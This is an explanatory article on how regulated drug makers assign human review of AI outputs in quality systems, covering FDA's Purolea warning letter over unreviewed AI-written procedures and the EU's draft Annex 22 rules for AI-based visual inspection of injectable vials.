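# Human review of AI exceptions in regulated quality systems: who checks safety, quality, bias and drift signals

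## Quality systems, AI warning signals and the people who answer for them

A quality system is the set of documented procedures, roles and records that a regulated company uses to ensure that its products are safe and meet specification. Makers of medicines and medical devices must run one by law. For medicines, the rules are known collectively as GxP, or "good practice", where x stands for a field such as manufacturing (GMP, or CGMP in the United States), clinical trials or drug safety. They are based on the idea that a company has to build quality into a product and cannot rely on testing alone, because a laboratory tests only a few tablets from a batch and patients take the others. *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), starts from this idea.

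Companies now use AI in their quality systems to read complaints, inspect vials and draft procedures. They built these systems to handle mistakes made by people and packing lines, and AI errors now go through the same process, so it helps to look first at how the systems handle the older kind of mistake.

### An ordinary problem, from detection to closure

In April 2026 the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, recalled a batch of the antidepressant sertraline because one pack contained a blister strip of another antidepressant, citalopram. An error at the manufacturing site caused the mix-up, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Antidepressant recalled after pack found to contain wrong drug* (2026). Pharmacies had to stop supplying the batch, quarantine any remaining stock of it and return it.

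Suppose a pharmacist finds such a strip and tells the company. Whoever takes the call opens a complaint record. A complaint is any report alleging that a product already on the market is deficient in quality, safety or performance. If a packing-line worker finds the same strip before the batch leaves the plant, the company records a deviation, which is a departure from an approved procedure or limit, and must investigate it. In either case, staff first contain the problem by separating the affected stock so that it cannot reach anyone, and the company can recall whatever has already gone out. Under FDA's 2006 guidance, staff may correct the fault in stock still in the building, let the product through with an authorised justification, put it to a use where the defect does not matter, or reject it.

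Investigators then look for the root cause, which might be strips left on the line from an earlier run. How much effort they put in should depend on the risk, according to FDA's *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009), the US edition of a model that regulators and industry agreed on internationally.

The next step is corrective and preventive action (CAPA), a term people use loosely for separate things. Pulling the batch corrects the immediate problem. Fitting a barcode reader that rejects foreign strips is corrective action, because it removes the cause. Fitting the same reader to lines that have never had a mix-up is preventive action. Adding a reader also changes an approved process, so it goes through change control, in which people from the relevant departments assess and approve the change before it takes effect. The record can close after somebody confirms that the change worked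 and did no harm elsewhere.

Closed records are still useful for finding trends. US rules require a review of each product at least once a year, and FDA recommends looking for trends more often where the risk is higher, since a slow rise in one kind of complaint may mean that a control is becoming less effective. Quality staff therefore already review problems both individually and in bulk. AI errors need both kinds of review, because a reviewer who looks only at individual cases will miss some errors.

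### Who does what

*Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a drug maker to have a unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The same unit approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, and has authority to review production records to make sure that staff have fully investigated any error. Companies now usually call it the quality unit and divide its work between quality control, which tests materials and judges whether each batch is fit for release, and quality assurance (QA), which approves procedures, reviews records, conducts audits and studies trends. The unit is normally independent of production, and FDA cautions it against taking over work that belongs to production staff, engineers or scientists.

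Process owner and system owner are terms from GAMP 5, a guide to computerised systems that drug companies widely follow. The process owner is the business manager who answers for a process, such as complaint handling, and for how its computer systems are used. A practitioner's blog post, *Annex 11 Section 5.1 “Cooperation”*, lists operations directors, laboratory managers and production managers as typical process owners. The system owner, often an IT manager, answers for the system's availability, access, security and configuration. The blogger thinks too many companies appoint junior system owners who can install a patch but lack the experience to judge the larger risks. This inexperience seems likely to matter more with AI, where a supplier's routine update can change the system's output for the same input.

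A subject matter expert, such as a nurse who assesses side-effect reports or a packaging engineer, knows the process or the medicine well enough to judge whether an AI output is right. The EU's draft rules on AI in medicine manufacturing would make this expert responsible for the description of what a model is for. PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, put out the draft text for consultation. Data scientists choose and evaluate models. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), which publishes the GAMP guides, counts them among the new roles that AI adds to established ones like the system owner. A data scientist can usually tell that a model's outputs have shifted, but needs the subject matter expert to judge whether the shift matters to a patient.

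Job titles don't specify what each person does with a given AI output, and reviewing an output is easily confused with being accountable for the decision or independently checking the review. Suppose a company's AI sorts incoming complaints by urgency. A complaint specialist reviews each proposed category and corrects it where needed. The process owner may never read a complaint, but is accountable for the decision to let an AI sort them, the number of specialists and the time each has per case. QA independently checks a sample of the specialists' reviews to see whether trained people did them, followed the approved procedure and caught the AI's errors. This last check extends QA's traditional role. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report on AI in side-effect monitoring from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), says QA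 staff should understand a company's human oversight well enough to judge whether it is adequate.

Small firms cannot always keep production and quality staff separate. FDA accepts that in very limited circumstances one person may do both jobs, and recommends that another qualified person who is not involved in production periodically review the quality work. The law gives the quality unit the power to decide on batches and procedures, as well as to check them, so a scheme in which "the business decides and quality checks" would be wrong for product release at a US drug plant. Under FDA's Q10 guidance, senior management has ultimate responsibility for an effective quality system and for ensuring that everyone's role is defined.

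### Four kinds of signal

A safety signal is information suggesting that a product may cause a previously unknown harm, or a known harm more often than before. AI can lose this information before anyone sees it. For example, a patient might write that a new tablet made her dizzy and, three paragraphs later, that she spent two nights in hospital. A language model could record the dizziness, miss the hospital stay and file the report as non-serious. A person could find the error by reading that one letter.

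Quality signals point to a defect in the product or the manufacturing process. For example, cameras with machine-learning software inspect filled containers of injectable medicine for cracks, particles and wrong fill levels. If the software normally rejects one vial in two hundred but rejects one in twenty from a single batch, either the batch is bad or the software is mistaking something harmless, such as an optical effect in a viscous liquid, for a defect. Machine learning may reduce false rejects of that kind, according to *The Role of Humans in the AI Age*, an article in ISPE's magazine (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026). One vial isn't enough to tell a bad batch from a software error, so staff have to hold and investigate the whole batch.

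Bias is a systematic difference in an AI system's errors between groups. The most important groups are patients of different sex, age or ethnicity, but bias arises the same way between factories. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari described a European drug company whose AI tool read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification, and every one looked reasonable. When the company compared a few months of results, it found that one site's deviations were always classed as medium or low risk. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a description lacked words the model had learned, such as "sterile", the model scored the deviation low or at most medium, and some of those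 deviations should have been high risk. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, with no error counts, but it shows how comparing groups can reveal errors that case-by-case approval missed.

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how inputs relate to correct answers. Side-effect reporting is prone to it because, as CIOMS points out, most reports are voluntary and reporting habits vary over time and between kinds of reporter. A model trained on doctors' letters may do well until the company launches a phone app and half its reports come from patients in their own words. The share of missed cases then rises too slowly to notice in any single day's output, so someone has to chart it from month to month.

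The categories overlap. In the phone-app example, drift produces a bias against patients' reports, and the missed reports may contain a safety signal. When dividing up the work, a problem's category matters less than the comparison that reveals it, because different people have the material for each comparison. The specialist has the letter, production has the batch, and often nobody has the table of error rates by site or by month unless the company has assigned someone to make it.

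### A wrong output or a failing system

An exception concerns one output. It may arise because the AI could not read a scanned form, the input fell outside the system's approved limits, or a reviewer suspects that the answer is wrong. Some systems raise exceptions themselves. CIOMS, for example, mentions arrangements in which an AI flags difficult cases for a human specialist. The specialist settles the case and records the correction.

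An alert about the whole system concerns every output, including those that people have already accepted, so correcting one case does not resolve it. If an algorithm has missed some serious side-effect cases, CIOMS suggests that people review every case the algorithm has classed as non-serious until the company understands the fault and has dealt with it. The company may also retrain the model on recent or difficult examples, or retire it when the remedies cost too much or achieve too little. The client in Pharmaceutical Online used change control. Its tool now needs a formal change and an assessment before any site whose data was not used in training may use it.

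Exceptions can together justify an alert, but only if someone counts them, which is hard for a reviewer working through a queue. Stockton and colleagues advise monitoring the fraction of AI outputs that reviewers change or add to. A fall in this fraction may mean that the model now suits its task better, or that tired reviewers have started to accept whatever it proposes, a tendency called automation bias. Someone has to check a sample of the original cases to tell which explanation is right.

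### How close a person stands to the decision

CIOMS uses three terms for human oversight of an AI system, taken from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, usually by reviewing each output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system as it acts, checks samples and steps in on exceptions. Human-in-command is the wider power to decide whether and how to use the system, including the power to override its decisions or not use it for a particular task.

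One system can have all of these forms of oversight. For example, managers decide to build a tool for side-effect reports (in command), experts help define its use and later check samples of its work (on the loop), and staff confirm individual outputs where the process is only partly automated (in the loop). The mix can change over time. CIOMS describes starting cautiously, with people reviewing a high percentage of outputs, then gradually reducing that percentage as the system performs well against indicators the company set beforehand. A company that wants no human in or on the loop of a side-effect monitoring process has to justify that with a risk assessment.

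The *ISPE GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a finer scale of five autonomy stages. The table lists them with examples from Stockton and colleagues.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs beside the process without influencing decisions | Work as before; may collect the AI's inputs and outputs | None given |
| 2 | Supports a decision | Actively decide on every output | Analysis of radiology images; most intake of side-effect reports |
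| 3 | Carries out a step of the process | Control and correct it | Drafting requirements and test scripts for validating software |
| 4 | Carries out a step and controls itself, signalling when inputs or outputs leave the specified range | Intervene when it signals | Automated visual inspection of injectables |
| 5 | Carries out a step, controls and corrects itself | No routine part in the step | None given |

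Stage 2 is roughly a human in the loop and stage 4 a human on the loop. Stage 3 is harder to place. In the software-validation example, a language model takes minutes to draft documents that used to take weeks, and people then verify and refine them, which sounds much like deciding on every output. A system can also move between stages. Stockton and colleagues think side-effect intake might go from stage 2 to stage 3 or even 4 for recurring kinds of case, once the model has proved reliable and consistent at extracting information.

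Which errors people can see depends on the stage. At stage 4, a person is alerted to a case only when it falls outside the specified range, so a confident mistake inside that range can be caught only through sampling, monitoring or a complaint. Stage 2 has risks too, even though a person decides on everything. The deviation tool that misjudged the packaging site was working under that kind of control, with a quality team approving each output. For both radiology and visual inspection, Stockton and colleagues want oversight to cover the model's performance in use as well as individual images or vials.

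For each of the four signals, a company needs to know who sees it first, who decides what to do, who checks that decision and who can stop the system. The last is the least obvious because several people share that power. The system owner can switch the software off. The process owner can return staff to manual work, if enough of them still know how to do it. The quality unit can refuse every batch the AI has passed, even while the software keeps running. FDA's 2006 guidance, which predates these systems, recommends procedures that define who is responsible for halting and resuming operations, but it leaves the choice of person to the company.

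## The Purolea warning letter: AI-written procedures and the duty to check them

The quality unit has both the power and the duty to approve or reject procedures. On 2 April 2026, FDA faulted a drug maker, Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, for neglecting that duty. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes, and had let AI write its manufacturing documents. FDA investigators spent three days at the plant in late October 2025. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA's warning letter to the company's owner, summarizes their main findings.

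### What the investigators found

The owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created specifications (the limits an ingredient or product must meet), procedures, and master production records (the standing instructions staff follow to make each batch). A mistake in a master production record can repeat in every batch until someone notices it.

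FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents to ensure they were accurate and complied with CGMP. The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The owner replied that she had not known of this requirement, because the AI agent had never told her.

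In the published letter, FDA redacted a detail about the AI agents, probably the product's name, and described no particular error in anything the agents wrote. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quoted a lawyer, Kalie Richardson, who called the documents "completely inaccurate", a stronger claim than FDA made. The case is good evidence of a missing review but little evidence of how often AI gets a procedure wrong.

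### Why the quality unit answers for what the software wrote

FDA relied on two sections of the drug manufacturing rules, 21 CFR 211.22(c) and 211.100. Section 211.22(c) makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. Section 211.100 requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve written production procedures, which the quality unit must then review and approve. It also requires staff to follow the procedures and to record and justify any deviation.

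Both sections apply regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. A company complies with 211.22(c) if its quality unit rejects a dangerous procedure written by an AI agent, but breaks the rule if staff start using even a flawless one without the unit's approval. FDA therefore needed no special rule on AI, as Gourav Pandey, a quality lead at the drug company Takeda, and Svyatoslav Borshchenko pointed out in BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026).

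Purolea's owner had in effect used the agent as a regulatory consultant. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* requires consultants to have enough education, training or experience to advise on their subject, and companies must record their names and qualifications. FDA did not cite that section against Purolea's use of AI, but it did advise the company to hire a consultant who meets the standard. The company would have remained responsible even if the agent's advice had been good, and Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) interprets this responsibility as covering an AI's omissions as well as its errors.

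### The AI finding among the others

Most of the violations FDA found had nothing to do with AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading-dock door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes. It relied on suppliers' certificates for its ingredients without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and did not adequately test ingredients at risk of a contaminant that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of the products were also unapproved new drugs.

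AI had nothing to do with the leaves. Its part in the missing tests is harder to judge, because FDA did not say whether an AI-written specification left them out or staff ignored a correct one. *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Global Key Solutions, searched FDA's letters and inspection reports for the words "artificial intelligence" and found five documents. In each, the remark about AI was one of eight or nine observations, and others were more serious and better established.

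Several law firms and consultants called Purolea's the first AI warning letter, while NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counted it as the fourth to mention AI. Both can be right because, according to Morgan Lewis, the earlier letters concerned AI products that FDA might regulate as medical devices. Hogan Lovells describes one such case, in which Exer Labs had listed its software as a tool for measuring exercise and then marketed it for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. Purolea was the first company to receive a warning letter for how it used AI to meet its own manufacturing obligations.

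A warning letter is weak precedent. According to FDA's procedures manual, the agency sends these letters to encourage voluntary compliance and give notice before enforcement action. No court reviews the reasoning before a letter is sent, and Purolea had little reason to contest it because it had already stopped making drugs. The finding under 211.22(c) is still relevant to any maker of finished drugs, because homeopathic companies work under the same rules as other drug makers. It is less directly relevant to device makers and drug-safety departments, which have different rules, although DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) warns of the same compliance risks wherever GxP work uses AI.

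As of early December 2026, no second letter of this kind appears to have followed. The consultancy Exponent (2026) was still using Purolea as its example in September.

### Does "any output" mean every output?

FDA wrote that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI in CGMP activities, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. This sentence has worried larger companies more than the rest of the letter.

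Read broadly, the duty to check covers every AI output. DLA Piper takes roughly that view, saying that a person must oversee, review and approve all AI-generated outputs and that FDA considers failure to do so a CGMP violation. Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug centre, supported this reading in remarks quoted in May 2026 by Health Law Advisor, the blog of the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Speaking about companies in general, he added that the reviewer must be an expert and must clear the output before anyone acts on it. His remarks carry some weight because FDA made him permanent director in September (Al-Faruque, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*, 2026).

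On the narrow reading, the quality unit must approve the documents and decisions that CGMP already reserves to it. These include procedures, specifications, the release of ingredients and finished batches, the reprocessing of failed batches and, under eCFR's *Production record review*, production records. Pandey and Borshchenko take a similar position in BioPharm International. They would not treat every prompt as a regulated event, and would give an outline for internal training a lighter review than a master production record. But they warn that a company cannot use a low risk rating to avoid a review the rules require.

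Suppose a large tablet plant produces 5,000 AI outputs a day. The numbers below are invented to show how much the readings differ.

| AI output | Number a day | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts of procedures and specifications | 20 | Quality unit reviews and clears each | The same |
| Small adjustments to tablet presses | 3,000 | Quality unit clears each before the press changes | Quality unit approves the limits in advance and reviews the data before it decides on the batch |
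| Shift notes sorted into "deviation" and "no deviation" | 1,900 | Quality unit clears each decision | Production staff use the tool under an approved procedure; the quality unit reviews the recorded deviations |
| Informal answers and summaries for staff | 80 | Quality unit clears each before anyone acts on it | No clearance unless the text enters a controlled record |

If a draft takes an hour to review and everything else takes two minutes, the broad reading requires 186 hours of work a day, or about 23 full-time reviewers. The presses would also have to wait for their reviews. Each person reviewing the two-minute items would have to check 240 in a shift, and the experiments on human reviewers discussed later give reason to doubt that anyone can do that attentively. The narrow reading requires 20 hours for the drafts, plus a review of batch data that the unit has to do anyway.

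The existing rules fit the narrow reading better. Companies must check what goes into and comes out of their computer systems, but under the eCFR text, how much and how often they check depends on how complex and reliable the system is. That would make little sense if the quality unit had to clear every output of every system. FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), a draft guidance on testing during production, is also flexible about automated adjustments. Minor adjustments typically do not need further approval from the quality unit if they stay within scientifically justified limits that the unit has approved, and if the unit reviews the production data before accepting or rejecting the batch.

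The draft is not binding, and it concerns process control, where engineers can set a numerical limit in advance, which nobody can do for a paragraph of text. Even for process control, FDA would require a company to combine a predictive model with tests or measurements of the real material. A model that assumes even mixing, for example, cannot detect that powder has begun to clump on the walls of the mixer.

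Tina Kiang, who heads the regulations and guidance division in FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, had told a conference in January that the quality unit controls how a company uses an AI's output (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*, 2026). Her description allows both readings, because a unit can exercise that control by clearing each output or by approving a procedure that sets out which outputs staff may use without asking. The second seems more sensible for the tablet plant, but a company that chooses it should write down its reasons, because Davis's remarks support the first.

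The narrow reading also has a gap. Sorting shift notes isn't a decision reserved to the quality unit, yet it determines which notes the unit sees. If the AI labels a real deviation "no deviation", nobody records or investigates it, so the unit needs to check a sample of the notes the AI dismisses. If one dismissed note in a hundred is really a deviation, a random daily sample of 100 will contain at least one on about 63% of days, and almost certainly within a week. The sample won't find every missed deviation, but it can alert the unit to have staff reread the rest. At two minutes a note, checking the sample adds a little over three hours of work a day.

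It remains unclear how much checking is enough. Health Law Advisor suggests that review could shrink as a company shows that a tool is reliable, but notes that quality staff have little incentive to cut back while they may be held responsible for violations. FDA may settle some of this in guidance. According to *FDA Guidance Plans for 2026*, the drug centre's plans for the year included a document on AI quality considerations in manufacturing. In July it added one on assuring the software of AI-based systems, as Eglovitch reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026). The centre is not obliged to issue either. The EU's draft rules would instead keep language models out of critical manufacturing uses.

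### Finding what the AI left out

Even a reviewer who reads every output can miss the problem at Purolea, a lack of process validation. Suppose an AI agent drafts a procedure for making a skin cream: weigh the ingredients, heat them, mix for twenty minutes, fill the tubes, label them. A reviewer could check every line, find nothing wrong and sign. Nothing in the draft would prompt her to ask how anyone knows that twenty minutes is long enough to spread the active ingredient evenly in every batch. Hubmayr's post on ISPE's blog, *What You’re Not Told by AI*, explains that a clean and professional procedure can omit process validation without any sign that something is missing.

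Richardson told Eglovitch that nobody at Purolea knew enough to see what the AI had got wrong. This is a more convincing explanation than automation bias, to which Hubmayr attributes the failure. The owner did not know the requirement existed, so she could have read the documents carefully and still missed the gap. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore not have been enough.

The reviewer needs a list of requirements that does not come from the draft. In BioPharm International, Pandey and Borshchenko recommend assembling the source material before the AI writes anything, including approved procedures, validation reports and commitments made to regulators. A subject matter expert then compares the draft with those sources and with how the site actually works. In the skin cream example, the expert would check whether a study supports twenty minutes of mixing.

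This method works when a document omits a step, but Purolea lacked a whole activity. A company can review all its documents one by one without noticing that one is missing. So the quality unit also needs a list of everything the plant must do, showing which document or record meets each requirement.

Writing that list requires knowledge of the field. FDA cited 211.100 for the missing validation, but a newcomer could read all of that section without learning that process validation was necessary. The section requires procedures "designed to assure" a drug's quality and never uses the word "validation". A neighbouring section, 211.110, requires companies to validate the performance of processes that may make the product vary, and FDA explains what it expects in separate guidance.

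An AI can help compile the list, but the agent that left a requirement out of the procedures may leave it out of the list too. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* mentions reports of companies that let an AI write documents and then rely on the same AI to review them. It suggests asking whether someone in the quality unit can explain why a requirement appears in a procedure and confirm that they checked it against the regulation. That is a good test of what the AI included, but to find omissions, an auditor can pick a requirement from the regulations and ask to see where the company meets it. If Purolea returns to making drugs, FDA wants a qualified consultant to audit its entire operation before the company tries to resolve its compliance status.

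## Automated visual inspection under the EU's draft rules for AI in medicine manufacturing

A machine on a filling line may inspect hundreds of vials a minute, too many for a person to approve every AI output. The company has to decide in advance how the machine should perform, and then notice when its performance changes. A draft of Annex 22, a new six-page part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, set out a way to do this in July 2025. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

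On a line that fills vials with an injectable medicine, for example, a machine might spin each vial, stop it and photograph it while the liquid is still moving, so that a loose particle changes place from one picture to the next. A machine-learning model then classes the vial as good or defective and gives a confidence score. An arm pushes any vial classed as defective off the line.

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models in "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, so they cannot keep learning while in use, and deterministic, so the same photographs always produce the same answer. An inspection model can meet both conditions if the company trains it, freezes it and tests the frozen version.

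### Before the machine inspects a batch

Under clause 3.1, a subject matter expert is responsible for the description of the model's purpose. On this line, that might be an engineer who has spent years with the product. The description has to cover everything the camera is likely to see, common or rare, including harmless things that could mislead the model, such as air bubbles or a droplet under the stopper. Under clause 4.2, a process expert is also responsible for the acceptance criteria, the scores the model must reach before the company uses it. The draft requires both documents to be approved before acceptance testing begins, so that nobody can choose the pass mark after seeing the result, but it does not specify who must approve them.

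The company may not set the pass mark below what its existing process achieves, so it needs to know how many defects its inspectors miss. The industry commentator Brian Drapeau writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they are automating. Visual inspection is easier to measure than most work, because a company can mix known defective vials into an inspector's tray and count how many the inspector catches.

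Testing the model is hard because defects are rare. The test set must be large enough to give a statistically sound result for each subgroup, such as a type of defect. If the model catches all 300 cracked vials in a test, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of cracks like them. But on a line where one vial in 10,000 is cracked, the company would need about three million vials to find 300 cracked ones, so it will probably have to crack some on purpose. The draft discourages companies from generating test data with AI. It also requires very reliable labels, so several experts may have to examine each vial independently.

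The people who develop the model must not see the test photographs. A developer who has seen them might adjust the model, perhaps without meaning to, to handle those particular vials, and the test would then not show how well it handles new ones. When the company splits its test data from a larger pool, clause 6.2 requires it to restrict access to the test set, log every access and keep no copies elsewhere. Clause 6.5 bars staff who have had access to test data from training the same model. A site with only two data scientists may find that impossible, so the draft allows someone who might have seen the data to work on training alongside a colleague who has not. The colleague can prevent files from being copied, but the person may still remember which photographs were difficult. Commenting on the draft, ISPE (2025) accepted the principle of independent test data but warned that the detailed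 arrangements might be very difficult to apply.

A model can score well for the wrong reason. It might learn to reject vials because of a reflection that happened to appear in most of the defective training examples. Clause 8 therefore requires the company to record which features of the test data led to each decision, for example with a heat map laid over the photograph, and to review those features before approving the test results. If the heat map highlights the reflection instead of the crack, the model has failed, even if its score is high.

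### The undecided vials

A model that can only label vials "good" or "defective" must choose one even when a photograph is unclear. Under Clause 9.2, companies must use a suitable confidence threshold and should consider an "undecided" outcome when confidence is very low. The clause doesn't specify what to do with undecided vials. The obvious option is to send them to trained inspectors as a queue of exceptions.

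The following numbers are invented. Suppose a batch has 100,000 vials, of which 100 are defective. If the model decides on every vial, it misses 7 defective ones and rejects 500 good ones. The company can instead set a threshold and send every vial that scores below it to inspectors, who examine 200 vials an hour and catch 80% of the defective ones. For simplicity, assume the inspectors never reject a good vial.

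| Confidence threshold | Undecided vials | Hours of manual inspection | Good vials the model rejects | Defective vials the model accepts | Defective vials the inspectors accept | Total defective vials missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 80% | 500 | 2.5 | 300 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 90% | 1,500 | 7.5 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 4,000 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% adds five hours of work and keeps two more defective vials from reaching patients. Raising it further to 95% adds another twelve and a half hours and lets one more defective vial reach patients. This is because the 2,500 vials added to the queue include ten defective ones, and inspectors catch eight of them, while the model alone would have rejected nine.

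Better inspectors would change the answer. If they caught 95% of the defective vials, a 95% threshold would let through about two per batch, and a 90% threshold between two and three. The model's test results are therefore not enough to choose a threshold, because the best setting also depends on the inspectors and the kind of defect. A hairline crack that lets in bacteria is far worse than a scratch on the glass, so a total that counts them equally could favour the wrong setting.

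The queue also can't reveal the model's confident mistakes. At the 90% threshold, the model accepts two defective vials among roughly 98,000. A random check of 500 accepted vials has about a 1% chance of finding either one. The company would learn more by running a set of known defective vials through the machine at the start of each shift. It may already have such a set, because the draft requires companies to keep physical test objects where relevant. It must also record how often it uses them. This matters because if developers keep adjusting the model to detect the defects in the same vials, it will eventually detect those and few others.

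Suppose the trays fill up one night and the shift supervisor wants to lower the threshold from 90% to 80%. This would save five hours a batch but let through two more defective vials. Clause 10.1 puts the model, the system and the whole process under change control and requires the company to evaluate whether any change needs a retest, but the draft doesn't specify who must approve the change. A data scientist can calculate the effect of the new setting, and the process expert can judge which defects the model would start to miss. The process owner is responsible for the inspection hours. But QA should give the final approval, because production would benefit from a shorter queue at the patients' risk.

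The inspectors are also revising Annex 11, the part of the guide on computerised systems, and their draft supports this separation. Under PIC/S's *Annex 11*, people involved in manufacturing should not have administrator rights on the systems they use. Only users with suitable access may change an alarm limit, and they must follow an approved procedure. A confidence threshold isn't strictly an alarm limit, but the same reasoning applies. The supervisor should not be able to change the threshold, and the IT administrator who can should do so only after the change is approved.

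### An alert at two in the morning

At the 90% threshold, 1.5% of vials are normally undecided. Suppose the figure climbs to 6% during a night shift. A lamp may have dimmed, the line may have started using slightly tinted vials from a new supplier, or the filling equipment may be shedding particles.

The draft covers each of these possibilities to some extent. Clause 10.3 requires regular monitoring of the model's performance and gives a change in lighting as an example. Clause 10.4 requires the company to monitor whether the inputs still match those the model was meant for, and to define measures of drift. The later case of a hospital alert explains these measures. Change control also covers the physical objects the model examines, so the tinted glass should not have come as a surprise. But this works only if the purchasing department knows that switching to a cheaper vial counts as a change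 to the AI system.

None of these clauses specifies who decides what to do if a problem arises overnight. Clause 2.1 calls for close cooperation between process experts, QA, data scientists, IT and consultants. They should all have defined responsibilities, but the company has to define them. The draft does not mention QA, data scientists or IT anywhere else. It states that performance "should be regularly monitored" but does not specify by whom.

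The Annex 11 draft lists more people who should cooperate than the current version does, including the process owner, the system owner, users, subject matter experts, QA, the IT department and vendors. QA is new to the list. According to a summary by Australia's medicines regulator (TGA, 2025), the current version names the process owner, the system owner, authorised persons and IT. The revised glossary does not define either kind of owner, and the list does not assign any of these people a particular decision.

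The new section on alarms is more useful for the night shift. A system needs an alarm for any event that the company relies on it to report and that someone must act on to protect the product. A sharp rise in undecided vials seems to qualify. Only users with suitable access may acknowledge a critical alarm. By acknowledging it, they confirm that appropriate action will follow, and they must add a comment explaining the acknowledgement. The system logs the user's name and role and the time, and staff later review the log to check whether people responded promptly and correctly.

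A second check is a review of the system's audit trail, an automatic record of what users did, including acknowledging alarms. Someone not directly involved in the work has to do this review, normally before the batch is released. Reviews that bear directly on release must be available to the qualified person, who certifies each batch in the EU. The qualified person therefore has a chance to find out if an operator dismissed the alert with the comment "ok".

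These rules produce a good record of who reacted and when. The company still has to decide whether the line stops and what happens to the vials the machine has accepted since its last successful check. It can't leave these decisions to the supplier, because the Annex 11 draft holds the company fully responsible even for systems operated by a vendor or its own IT department.

Authority to stop and restart the machine could sensibly depend on the harm a mistake would cause. An unnecessary stop loses some production, so anyone on the shift could be allowed to stop the machine. Restarting too early could put defective vials on the market, so a restart should require an explanation from the process expert and agreement from QA. The data scientist can help with the explanation by comparing the night's photographs with earlier ones. QA should also decide whether to hold and reinspect the vials already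 accepted, since that is a decision about the product. The system owner gets the lamp replaced.

ISPE asked the inspectors to delete the sentence in clause 4.2 that makes a process expert responsible for the acceptance criteria, arguing that regulators should state what they require and leave the method to companies. The deletion would make the draft even less specific about people's responsibilities. ISPE also asked the inspectors to define "subject matter expert", which the draft does not do. This second request is easier to support than the first. A company can choose its own statistical method without harm, but if no particular person is responsible for the acceptance criteria, the company may lower them so that a failing model passes.

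### When a person makes up for missing tests

A firm that makes a rare medicine in small batches may never collect enough defective vials to test a model properly. It could still use the model to mark suspicious spots on photographs, with an inspector deciding on every vial.

Clause 3.3 allows this arrangement, in which a model contributes to a person's decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model. The description of the model's use must then state the inspector's responsibility, and the company must monitor the inspector's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires records of the work and may also require people to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company tested the model.

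Bhandari, the consultant who described the deviation tool in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this a trade and considers the human side harder. Most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. A company could test a vial inspector by adding vials with known defects to the inspector's work without warning, or by presenting the same vials again a few weeks later and comparing the answers.

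Drapeau would go further and approve each reviewer for a specific task and system version. If the supplier updated the model, the company would reassess the reviewer, because the new version may make different mistakes. He also wants reviewers to prove under realistic time pressure that they can detect specific errors. A certificate from a general course on AI risk would count for little. Reassessing reviewers would be expensive where suppliers update their models every few weeks, but an inspection model under change control shouldn't change that often.

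The table shows why the monitoring matters. If the inspectors' catch rate falls from 80% to 60% late in a shift, six defective vials per batch go undetected at the 90% threshold instead of four. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 80%, but without anyone proposing, assessing or signing for the change.

Read literally, clause 3.3 applies only where the company has reduced its testing of the model. Inspectors who review vials that a fully tested model left undecided would fall outside it, although the ordinary rules for manual inspection should still cover them. The draft also doesn't specify how far a company may reduce testing. A company could present almost any weak test as "diminished" effort and rely on its inspectors to compensate.

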